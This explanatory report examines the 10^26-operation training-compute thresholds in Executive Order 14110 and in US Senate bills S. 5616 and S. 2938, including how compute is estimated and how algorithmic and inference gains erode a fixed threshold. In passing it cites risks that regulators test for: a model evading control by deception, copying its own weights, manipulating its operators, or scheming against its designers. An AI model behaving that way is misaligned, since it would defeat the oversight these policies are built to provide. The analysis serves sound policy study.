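# Training-compute thresholds for frontier models in US congressional AI bills

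## What training compute measures and how 10^26 entered federal policy

A training-compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Several proposals in the US Congress since 2024 would use such a threshold to determine which models are regulated, usually 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). None had become law by early December 2026.

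A bill uses the compute threshold to define which models it covers. A model above the threshold that also meets any second test in the bill, such as a minimum training cost or a minimum revenue for the developer, is a "covered model", and its developer has duties that vary by bill. Developers have no such duties for models below the threshold, however capable those models are. Changing the threshold alone therefore changes which developers must comply.

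According to Sexton's (2026) memo for the think tank Third Way, *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, laws most often use training compute to define "frontier" models, the most advanced of their time. California and New York both set the threshold at 10^26 operations in their AI safety laws. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25, a tenth of that.

### Counting operations

An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. The usual wording in bills is "integer or floating-point operations". Integers are whole numbers, and floating-point numbers are the format computers use for decimals. Most AI training uses floating-point operations, so the common abbreviation is FLOP.

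Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while operations per second measures the speed of a chip or data centre. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that speed, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. Reaching 10^26 in a year would take roughly 10,000 A100s running constantly at full speed, and more in practice, because real chips never sustain that speed for a year.

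News reports often confuse total operations with operations per second. A CIO Dive article on the 2023 executive order gave its threshold as 10^26 operations *per second*, and ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* did the same a year later. The mistake is a big one, because a data centre that fast could finish a training run at the threshold in one second.

For a language model, a developer can estimate the total from two numbers. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that make up the model. The second is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text, counting repeats. The usual estimate is:

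**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training software then compares the model's prediction with the real next token and works backwards to find out how each parameter should change. At every layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's inputs. It needs the second result before it can move to the layer below. Each calculation takes two operations per parameter, so the backward pass adds four, for a total of six.

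This approximation ignores some smaller computations, such as relating tokens to one another, which takes more compute as the passage gets longer. It also assumes a "dense" model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token. Some models send each token through only part of the network, and for those only the active parameters count.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

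6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

That is well under the line. A dense model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens lands on the other side:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^26

The same trillion-parameter model would slip back under the line with 16 trillion tokens, at 9.6 × 10^25.

The formula doesn't specify which training to count. Developers first put a model through one very large run (pre-training), then refine it in further rounds, such as fine-tuning on chosen examples. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They say fine-tuning usually takes around 1% of pre-training compute, and that outside companies often fine-tune a model repeatedly, so a cumulative count would need endless re-measuring. But they also cite estimates that such refinements can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.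 A recital of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. No standard method of measurement existed when Heim and Koessler wrote, which matters mainly for models near the threshold.

### The case for compute as a legal trigger

Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it exists, and some of the rules lawmakers have in mind, such as security against theft, need to apply during training. Lawmakers would presumably prefer to regulate models by how dangerous they are, but compute is one of the few things a developer knows in advance. A large run occupies tens of thousands of chips, so companies plan the total compute carefully for financial reasons.

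Training compute also has some connection to ability. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which more compute lowers a model's "loss", its error on the prediction task it trains on. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on other tasks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a commentary in Transformer, argues from this that the models with the most training compute are the ones to test, because they have consistently been the leading language models and new dangers will probably appear in them first.

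Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 run costs about $70 million, compared with $7 million for 10^25, assuming what they call a rather optimistic price for renting chips. Staff and earlier experiments cost extra. University groups and most start-ups don't spend that much on one run, so a high threshold exempts them without the law having to define "small developer". This protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys from machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a $70 million run would cost about $35 million two years later.

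Compute is also fairly hard to manipulate. A developer can tune a model to do worse on a particular benchmark without making it much less useful, but cutting compute while keeping the same methods produces a weaker model. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model or its data.

Heim and Koessler insist that compute is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but each correlation is loose. Risk also depends on factors outside the model, such as who wants to misuse it and how well society can cope. They want regulators to use compute as a first filter. A model that crosses the threshold should come to the government's attention, and its developer should have to test it. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer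 must keep. They accept some precautions based on compute alone, as long as the developer can drop them if the model turns out to be harmless.

Other fields use similar filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and only then carries out a full ecological risk assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act gives extra scrutiny to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though many of them may be doing nothing wrong. By this standard, a bill can sensibly require reports and tests for models above 10^26 operations, but crossing that threshold is not nearly enough to justify a ban. Critics think the threshold is poor even as a filter, and ABC News reported that by the summer of 2024 they were attacking both the 2023 executive order and a California bill for relying on it.

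### Executive Order 14110

The 10^26 figure entered federal policy on October 30, 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models". The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning from raw data without human labels), has at least tens of billions of parameters, and works across a wide range of contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception.

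A company can't check much of that in advance. So the order told the Secretary to write technical conditions for reporting, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, these figures applied:

| What the line covers | Line | Kind of quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations | Total |
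| Models trained primarily on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations | Total |
| Computing clusters in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second | 10^20 operations per second, at the theoretical maximum | Speed |

So the famous number began as a placeholder, and the power to change it lay with a cabinet department.

A cluster exactly at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the model threshold of 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or under twelve days. A separate provision used both thresholds. It told Commerce to propose rules requiring US cloud companies to report when a foreign customer trained a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The provisional definition of such a model was one trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster that met the 10^20 threshold.

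The biology threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one, and Section 4.2 doesn't explain why. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether a lower threshold for biology made sense. Specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, so a low threshold can cover many developers. There was also little evidence that more compute makes these tools more capable. They knew of one model that, by an outside estimate, had reached the biology threshold by July 2024.

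The order also defines an operation as "any mathematical operation or assignment" involving the relevant kind of number. In programming, an assignment stores a value. Read literally, the definition covers more than the additions and multiplications behind the factor of six, and Section 4.2 gives no counting method that would settle what to include.

Companies above the compute threshold for models had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures, and who held the model's weights (the trained parameters). They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They did not need permission to train or release a model. The order did not say what would happen if a company reported that its model was dangerous, and experts interviewed in *Why Biden's AI Executive Order Only Goes So Far* (Henshall, 2023) disagreed about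 whether the government would step in.

### Why 10^26

The order does not explain the figure. A senior administration official told CIO Dive that, as they understood it, the threshold would not cover any system then on the market, and called it "a primarily forward-looking action for the next generation of models". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who attended a White House briefing, similarly told Henshall that the threshold was meant to exclude current models and probably cover the next generation.

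At the time, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable public model, had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. Epoch also found that the compute behind AI models had been doubling every six months, a pace at which a fivefold increase takes about fourteen months. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler still knew of no model officially reported above the threshold.

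This reason concerns timing. The officials claimed only that the models they wanted to hear about would be bigger than GPT-4, not that anything in particular happens to a model at 10^26 operations. According to ABC News, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a 2024 California bill with the same threshold, defended it in a similar way, saying that it spared models that existing evidence showed could not cause critical harm.

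The figure was also in circulation before the order. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a policy paper published in July 2023, suggested that a regulator could treat any broadly capable model above some amount of compute, "for example" 10^26 operations, as potentially dangerous. It also floated a blanket exemption for models below "(say)" the same figure, so that small and academic developers would know they were exempt, and estimated that the computing for a run of that size would cost close to $100 million or more. The paper offered the figure tentatively, recommended no particular definition, and raised the idea of a threshold that falls by formula as training methods improve. The order cites no source for its number, so it is unclear whether its drafters took it from this paper. The number appears to be a round one just above the compute used to train the largest models of 2023.

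### From the order to Congress

Commerce put the reporting duty into practice on January 26, 2024, by sending a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. That September it proposed a standing reporting system in the Federal Register notice *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). A company would notify the department each quarter if it was training a model above the threshold or intended to within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer detailed questions. A company that dropped out of scope would keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Commerce kept the order's figures and said it expected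 to update them as the technology advanced.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. His administration chose another method in a June 2026 order. Under that order, agencies design a classified benchmarking process to identify "covered frontier models", and the National Security Agency has the final say, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). But a group of senators had already borrowed the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order for a legislative framework in April 2024, before the order was revoked.

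## 2024: the Senate framework and the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

Four senators brought the executive order's figure to Congress on April 16, 2024. Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (a Democrat) and Angus King (an independent) sent a letter and a two-page proposal to the colleagues leading the Senate's work on AI. *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2024) presented the proposal as the first congressional framework to deal only with extreme risks from advanced AI, by which the senators meant biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The proposal had no legal force. In December, the four senators and Senator Maggie Hassan turned it into a bill, S. 5616.

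### The April 2024 framework

The proposal applies to "frontier models". AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a copy in an online archive of AI policy documents, gives two conditions, and a model has to meet both:

- its training took more than 10^26 operations; and
- it is either "broadly-capable, general purpose" and usable for many different tasks, or intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

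The second condition, which concerns a model's capabilities or intended use, probably excluded very few models, because the largest models of the time were general-purpose language models, which easily meet it. The alternative test for specialised models covered even fewer models, because the senators left out the executive order's lower threshold of 10^23 for biology. A biological model had to exceed 10^26 like any other, although such tools need far less compute, as Heim and Koessler noted.

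The framework's only justification for 10^26 is that it is "the standard identified by Executive Order 14110". The figure would be "reevaluated on a regular basis" as technology advances, but the framework doesn't specify who would do this or what would justify changing it. But the order, issued six months earlier, had used 10^26 only as a stopgap, and the senators acknowledge in their letter that it "initially" defined the models this way.

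The senators also wanted the framework to cover only future models. The Office of Senator Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* describes the covered models as "still yet to be developed". But some of the evidence in the senators' letter came from existing models. In one study it cites, a language model produced instructions for building a dirty bomb. The senators conceded that a dedicated person could find much of this information online, but saw the greater danger in a single tool that gathers it for non-experts. This evidence supports concern about more capable models, but it doesn't justify a threshold of 10^26 in particular.

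Developers of frontier models would have to notify a federal oversight body before starting a training run. They would also have to build in safeguards against the four risks and follow cybersecurity standards to prevent theft or leaks of the model. Before release, they would have to undergo an evaluation and obtain a licence. The evaluation could consider only whether those safeguards were sufficient.

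Licences would be tiered. A low-risk model could get one for open-source release, which lets anyone download and modify it, while a riskier model might get one only for vetted customers or limited public use. Developers would have to apply if their model was above the compute threshold, and what they could then do with it would depend on the evaluation. Heim and Koessler similarly recommend using compute as a first filter, but under this scheme even a harmless model above the threshold would need a licence.

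The senators left open who would run the system. Their options were a new body linking several agencies, the Department of Commerce, the Department of Energy, or a new agency.

### Responses to the framework

The senators invited comments until May 17, 2024. On that day the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the dangers of smarter-than-human AI, sent Romney's office a letter, MIRI's *Re* (2024). It welcomed the framework as "an excellent first step" but thought that the threshold would probably have to fall over time. Better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability, and MIRI put the pace at a halving about every eight months. Two years contain three such halvings, so the requirement would fall to an eighth:

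10^26 ÷ 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25

If that pace held, a model trained in April 2026 would need only 1.25 × 10^25 operations to match one trained exactly at the threshold in April 2024, which would put it well below a fixed threshold.

MIRI called the existing numbers "initial heuristics" and considered it essential that the regulator could update them quickly. It thought thresholds based on capabilities should ideally replace them eventually, but accepted compute for the time being because a model's abilities are unknown before training.

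In its letter, MIRI mainly asked for evaluations of "model autonomy", a risk left out of the senators' framework, which concentrated on people misusing models. These evaluations would test whether a model might, for example, copy its own weights to another computer or manipulate the people running it. A model could do such things during training or internal testing, so MIRI wanted evaluations to start then. It also asked for external audits, arguing that AI companies shouldn't be the judges of their own work.

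In June advice on a separate Senate roadmap for AI, the Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, recommended several thresholds, including one for training compute, and said that meeting any one should put a system under extra scrutiny. The framework requires a model to meet all of its conditions, so it covers fewer models than it would if any one were enough. Under the institute's approach, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be covered because of a worrying test result, for example, whereas the framework would exempt it whatever it could do.

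Other critics were more concerned about the oversight body than the compute threshold. In PYMNTS's *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, Nicholas Reese of New York University called a new agency for this purpose "an extreme step" and warned that it would add a layer of approval for the military and the intelligence services. He also thought the hardest part would be defining which kinds of AI and which uses the plan covered. The compute threshold is a definite criterion for coverage, but "broadly capable" is much vaguer, and the framework doesn't specify how a developer should judge it.

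IBM opposed licensing altogether. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the company wanted the courts to hold developers and users liable for harm. Romney told the same outlet in June that his proposal was unlikely to pass that year "because we move as slow as molasses".

### The definition in S. 5616

Romney introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* in the U.S. Senate on December 19, 2024. Under the bill, a model must meet three conditions to be a "covered frontier artificial intelligence model".

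The first condition is that training took more than 100,000,000,000,000,000,000,000,000 (10^26) operations. The clause uses the word "operations" without the usual "integer or floating-point", and the bill has no rule for counting them, so it is unclear whether later fine-tuning adds to the total.

The second condition keeps the framework's two alternatives. A model meets it if it is broadly capable, general-purpose and able to complete a variety of downstream tasks, or if its developer designed it to produce outputs relating to biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. "Biology" is broader than the framework's "bioengineering", but a specialised model must still pass 10^26 operations first.

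The framework and the bill both pair a compute threshold with a test of what a model can do or is designed for, but neither has a cost test like the $100 million one in California's 2024 bill. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies could therefore reach the compute threshold and have no exemption for low spending, even though the bill's opening section says new requirements should not "bar new entrants".

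The third condition, which is new, is that the model "is accessible to users in the United States". This covers foreign models that Americans can use but excludes models that American companies offer only abroad. The condition is hard to reconcile with duties that apply before release, because a model that nobody outside the company can use may not be accessible to "users". The bill doesn't say whether a developer's own staff count as users.

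The bill also defines "developer" broadly, as anyone who "develops, trains, pre-trains or fine-tunes, or creates" a covered model or takes steps to start a training run for one. Read literally, the definition includes a small company that downloads a covered model and fine-tunes it on legal documents with a tiny fraction of the original compute. That company would have the same duties as the firm that used 10^26 operations to train the model.

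The sponsors described their bill as limited to models "yet to be developed", but its definition contains no date. The definition excluded older models only because its compute threshold was too high for them to meet.

### What crossing the line triggers

Developers of covered models would have to follow government standards for red-teaming and cybersecurity and report on how they did so. The red-teaming standards could deal only with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks. Release brings in a further procedure, run by a new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce under a Senate-confirmed Under Secretary:

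1. The developer tests the model with an evaluation that the office has designed.
2. It notifies the office in writing that it wants to deploy the model, and submits the results.
3. The Under Secretary may open a review, and has 90 days from accepting the notice to finish it.
4. If the review finds "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security in any of the five areas, the Under Secretary may prohibit deployment, and must explain why.
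5. The developer can ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit in either case.

The evaluation compares a model's risks with a baseline, which is a person's ability to create such a threat without access to a covered model. That person could presumably still use a model below the 10^26 threshold. If those models become more dangerous, the baseline rises and a covered model looks less risky by comparison.

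The evaluation requirement applies only to someone "seeking to deploy" a model, so a company that never offers its model to outsiders would not need an evaluation. The bill also forbids the Under Secretary to require evaluations for risks beyond the five, which rules out compulsory tests for the autonomy risks that MIRI had put first.

Failing to comply with any provision of the bill could bring a fine of up to $1 million per day. The prison term of up to 10 years would apply only to someone who knowingly deploys a model after the Under Secretary has prohibited it.

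### From a licence to a possible veto

| | Framework, April 2024 | S. 5616, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Condition on US access | None | Accessible to users in the United States |
| Risks | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
| Before training | Notify the oversight body | No notice |
| Before release | Evaluation and a tiered licence | Evaluation and notice; the office may review and prohibit |
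| Changing the line | Regular re-evaluation, with no one named to do it | The Commerce Secretary recommends and Congress decides |

The biggest change is that the bill drops the framework's licence requirement. The framework required government approval before a developer could release a model. Under the bill, the government must act to block a release, and it can decide not to review a model at all. The bill doesn't expressly require developers to wait during a review, although it lets the Secretary set timelines by regulation.

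Senator Maggie Hassan's office called this arrangement a "presumption of approval" in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*. FedScoop repeated the phrase in *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish an AI safety office in Commerce*, but it does not appear in the bill. The sponsors also compared the review to that of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies for security risks.

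S. 5616 also dropped the framework's licence tiers, which would have let an official approve a model for vetted hospitals and laboratories but not for public download. The bill gives the Under Secretary only the power to prohibit deployment, and "deploy" covers everything from selling access to open-source release. A developer could still limit its plans or add safeguards and then ask for another review.

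Moran said the changes followed feedback from the tech industry, government and others, but the sponsors did not say whose objections led them to drop the licence. They kept the developer in charge of running the evaluation, which they called a "take-home test" in their release. This is roughly the arrangement MIRI had warned against. The office would design the test and check the results, and could demand more material.

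### Who could change the number

At least every two years, the Secretary of Commerce would have to send Congress "recommended changes, if any" to the definition of a covered model, based on the capabilities of AI models to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. The Secretary could recommend a lower compute threshold or a different kind of test, but Congress would have to pass another law to put either into effect.

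This clause contains only the duty to recommend, but the drafting is confusing. The bill gives the clause the heading "Alternate definition" and applies the main definition "except as provided" in it, as though the clause contained a second definition that could replace the main one.

This power is weaker than the one in Biden's order, which let Commerce replace the 10^26 threshold itself. It also allows much slower updates than MIRI wanted. By MIRI's estimate, the compute needed for a given ability could fall eightfold between recommendations, not counting the time Congress took to act. The arrangement does let elected legislators decide who must obey the law, and it gives companies a definition that an official can't suddenly change. But it relies on Congress to revisit a technical definition every few years, and Romney had complained about how slowly Congress moves.

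### The data-centre line

S. 5616 also has a threshold for speed. A "covered data center" is a set of machines in one place with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second. Biden's order used the same speed, at which 10^26 operations take about 11.6 days. Real training runs don't reach the theoretical maximum, partly because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% of the maximum, the same run would take:

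10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2,500,000 seconds ≈ 29 days

The data-centre threshold therefore applies to facilities that could train a covered model in about a month. Reaching it would take roughly 320,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. A facility a tenth as large, also running at 40% of peak speed, could perform the same 10^26 operations in about 289 days, and its owner would not have to report it. A developer could also split a training run across several smaller sites.

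Even owners of facilities above the threshold would have to report only their name and the facility's location, not what anyone was training there. The bill would separately require cloud companies and sellers of advanced chips to check the identity of foreign customers, which might reveal some of the smaller facilities.

### Support and lapse

Groups that wanted federal oversight of advanced AI welcomed the bill. The Center for AI Policy said in *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) that it would provide "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation", and praised the 90-day deadline as friendly to business. The statement includes no estimate of what the tests and security standards would cost a developer, so the claim about cost is hard to assess. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, also supported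 the bill. Its president, Brad Carson, called it a "launchpad for action next Congress", MacKenzie reported in *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*.

The Center for AI Policy acknowledged that the bill had come too late to pass and described it as a blueprint for 2025. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation the day Romney introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* lists no later action. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended on January 3, 2025, fifteen days after its introduction.

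## 2025: the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the dispute over a fixed number

On September 29, 2025, nearly nine months after S. 5616 lapsed, two other senators, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938). The bill used the 10^26 threshold again, without any second test.

### What S. 2938 would require

The bill defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as any AI system trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The definition has no cost or revenue test and does not require the system to be general-purpose. Unlike S. 5616, the bill would therefore cover a video generator trained with enough compute.

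Developers of these systems would have to join an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program, which the Department of Energy would set up within 90 days of enactment. They would have to give the department a system's code, training data and weights on request. Testers would estimate the likelihood of "adverse AI incidents". These include loss of control, weaponisation by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and "scheming behavior", meaning attempts by an AI system to deceive its designers or operators. They also include a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets. The list is much broader than the one in S. 5616, which allowed no compulsory evaluations for autonomy risks.

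Nobody could deploy a covered system without taking part in the Department of Energy's testing program. The bill sets no safety criteria that a model must meet, although Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) said it would bar deployment until a model met them. A developer complies by participating and supplying what the department requests, and then receives a report on the risks. The Secretary of Energy could not reject a model with bad results, but slow testing could still delay a release because the bill doesn't define when participation is complete.

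"Deploy" means giving access to people outside the developer's custody, but a developer must participate even if it keeps its model in-house. Breaking either rule would carry a fine of at least $1 million per day, even for a small company. S. 5616 set that amount as the maximum fine.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight and update it every year. The plan would have to include options such as licensing and account for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency". The programme would also develop options for managing artificial superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

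The Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system by rule, and it could replace compute with another criterion. The definition would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president. Congress would have a finished text to vote on, which the recommendations required by S. 5616 might not have provided. But the bill has no fast-track procedure for the vote, so the 10^26 threshold would stay in force until Congress acted.

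The Senate referred S. 2938 to its commerce committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* lists the referral as the latest action.

### No stated reason for the number

The bill gives no reason for setting its threshold at 10^26. Neither do the sponsors' statements in *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), published by Senator Hawley's office. Hawley called for "common-sense testing" of the most advanced systems, and Blumenthal spoke of threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) quoted a memo on the bill but also reported no reason for the number.

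In 2023, officials said they wanted a threshold above every existing model. By 2025, 10^26 no longer met that aim. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data to exceed 10^26, so S. 2938 would have applied to existing models from the start.

A year earlier, the computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that no government using a threshold of 10^26 or 10^25 had explained why it chose that number over a higher or lower one. Larger models produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but Hooker pointed out that both problems already grow with size far below these thresholds.

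### Two readings of "computing power"

The threshold applies to systems "trained using a quantity of computing power" above 10^26 operations. Elsewhere, the bill defines computing power as any processing capacity or similar resource used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models. The bill doesn't reconcile this definition, which includes running a model, with a threshold that refers only to training.

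On the narrow reading, the definition only describes a kind of resource, and the words "trained using" limit the threshold to the part of that resource that goes into training. Nextgov read the bill this way.

On the broad reading, the definition replaces the term wherever it appears, so operations spent on running the model for customers count too. A model could then cross the threshold after its release. Suppose a dense model has 200 billion parameters and took 6 × 10^25 operations to train. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or 4 × 10^11, so the model would reach the threshold after:

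(10^26 − 6 × 10^25) ÷ (4 × 10^11) = 10^14 tokens

At a trillion tokens a day, that is 100 days of use. The developer would then be deploying an advanced system and would owe at least $1 million a day if it had not joined the programme.

The narrow reading is more natural, because the bill uses the past tense ("was trained") and a developer could hardly plan around a total that depends on its customers. Even on that reading, the definition might matter, because developers often run a model during training to generate practice answers or check its progress, and the words "validate" and "run" support counting those operations.

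Other gaps are unrelated to this definition. Hooker asks how to count compute for models that send each token through only some of their parts, and recommends including the compute for all the parts. She also asks whether a product built from several models should count as one. S. 2938 defines an AI system as a "model, program, or tool", but has no rule for deciding whether it covers a program that combines three models, each trained separately with 4 × 10^25 operations, for a total of 1.2 × 10^26.

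### Better algorithms

Even if training compute could be counted clearly, a fixed threshold would have the problem that developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, as MIRI noted in 2024. Hooker's evidence comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of openly available language models. In about two years, the best daily scores for models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39% to 77%. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beat Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Hooker credits cleaner training data and better techniques, such as fine-tuning models to follow instructions.

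These comparisons are suggestive, but they use parameter counts, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text. At six operations per parameter per token, training an 8-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes as much compute as training an 80-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion. The leaderboard models were also trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. Hooker shows that size is a poor guide to ability across different years and developers, but not that small models match the best large ones of their own time.

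Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the techniques behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. Epoch calls this a rough figure based on limited data, and it varies by benchmark. If it is about right, an ability that once needed 10^26 operations of pre-training now needs about 10^25.

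The seven-year life of S. 2938's programme gives such gains a long time to build up. At MIRI's pace of one halving every eight months, seven years contain 10.5 halvings:

10^26 ÷ 2^10.5 ≈ 7 × 10^22

Nobody knows whether the pace would hold that long. But even at half that pace, the compute needed would fall below 3 × 10^24.

Defenders of the threshold can answer that the largest developers use the better algorithms too, so their biggest models should still be the first to show a new ability. A first filter in Heim and Koessler's sense only has to catch those models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) accepts that compute can be a poor proxy for risk, but concludes that compute and cost may be the only tenable proxies until governments can evaluate AI systems well. Requiring a developer to register does little harm even if the threshold is badly placed, but restrictions on deployment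 need a careful weighing of drawbacks and benefits.

S. 2938 falls between those two cases. It would mainly produce information and give the government experience in testing. But a developer might have to hand over its model's weights and wait for officials before releasing it, which is much more demanding than registering.

The argument that dangerous capabilities appear first in models above the threshold also has a limit. Suppose the Energy Department finds that one such model can help with a biological attack. Two years later, a different company might build an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, below the threshold. Officials would know of the danger, but the new developer would have no duties under the bill. Heim and Koessler consider "effective compute", which adjusts the count for better methods, a highly promising alternative. A run of 10^25 operations with methods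 ten times as efficient would count as 10^26, though regulators would first need an agreed measure of efficiency.

### Compute spent elsewhere

Algorithmic progress changes how much ability a developer gets from each training operation. Another difficulty is that some of the compute behind a model's performance is used during inference, not training. A reasoning model can write out thousands of intermediate steps, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. On the narrow reading, S. 2938 does not count this compute.

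In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Toby Ord (2025) of the University of Oxford cites an estimate that ten times more inference compute can match the performance gain from 3 to 10 times more pre-training compute. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations performs like one trained with 10^27 when it uses 10,000 times more inference compute.

That example depends on fairly favourable assumptions. A factor of 10,000 is four tenfold steps. If each step improves performance as much as a threefold increase in pre-training compute, the gain is 3^4, or 81, and the model performs like one trained with 8.1 × 10^25 operations, still below the threshold. If each step matches a tenfold increase, the model performs like one trained with 10^28. Ord also notes that the gains often level off after a few such steps, although companies are finding ways to extend them. He thinks OpenAI's deep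 research tool may well have outperformed a system pre-trained with 10^26 operations while technically staying below that threshold.

Few people could afford 10,000 times the usual inference compute for every question, but someone who wants help with a chemical or biological weapon may need only a few very good answers. The broad reading of "computing power" wouldn't solve this problem, because under it a model's use is added up across all customers. A popular chatbot that answers simple questions would cross the threshold sooner than a little-used model that spends days on a single question.

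Ord doesn't conclude that legislators should drop compute thresholds. Models with more training compute also benefit from more inference, so the most capable systems are still likely to use a lot of both. One fix he considers is a lower threshold, such as 10^24, for models whose later training prepares them for heavy inference. He warns that this would add complexity and blur the line between covered and uncovered models.

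Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and adjusts to feedback on its answers, causes a different problem. It is a form of training, so its operations should count, but it can make a smaller run more productive. According to Epoch's comparison of two OpenAI models, most language models used to get about 100 times more pre-training than post-training, the refinement that follows. From about September 2024, developers learned to use far more post-training effectively. In Epoch's example, a model that needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could achieve the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million using the newer techniques, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

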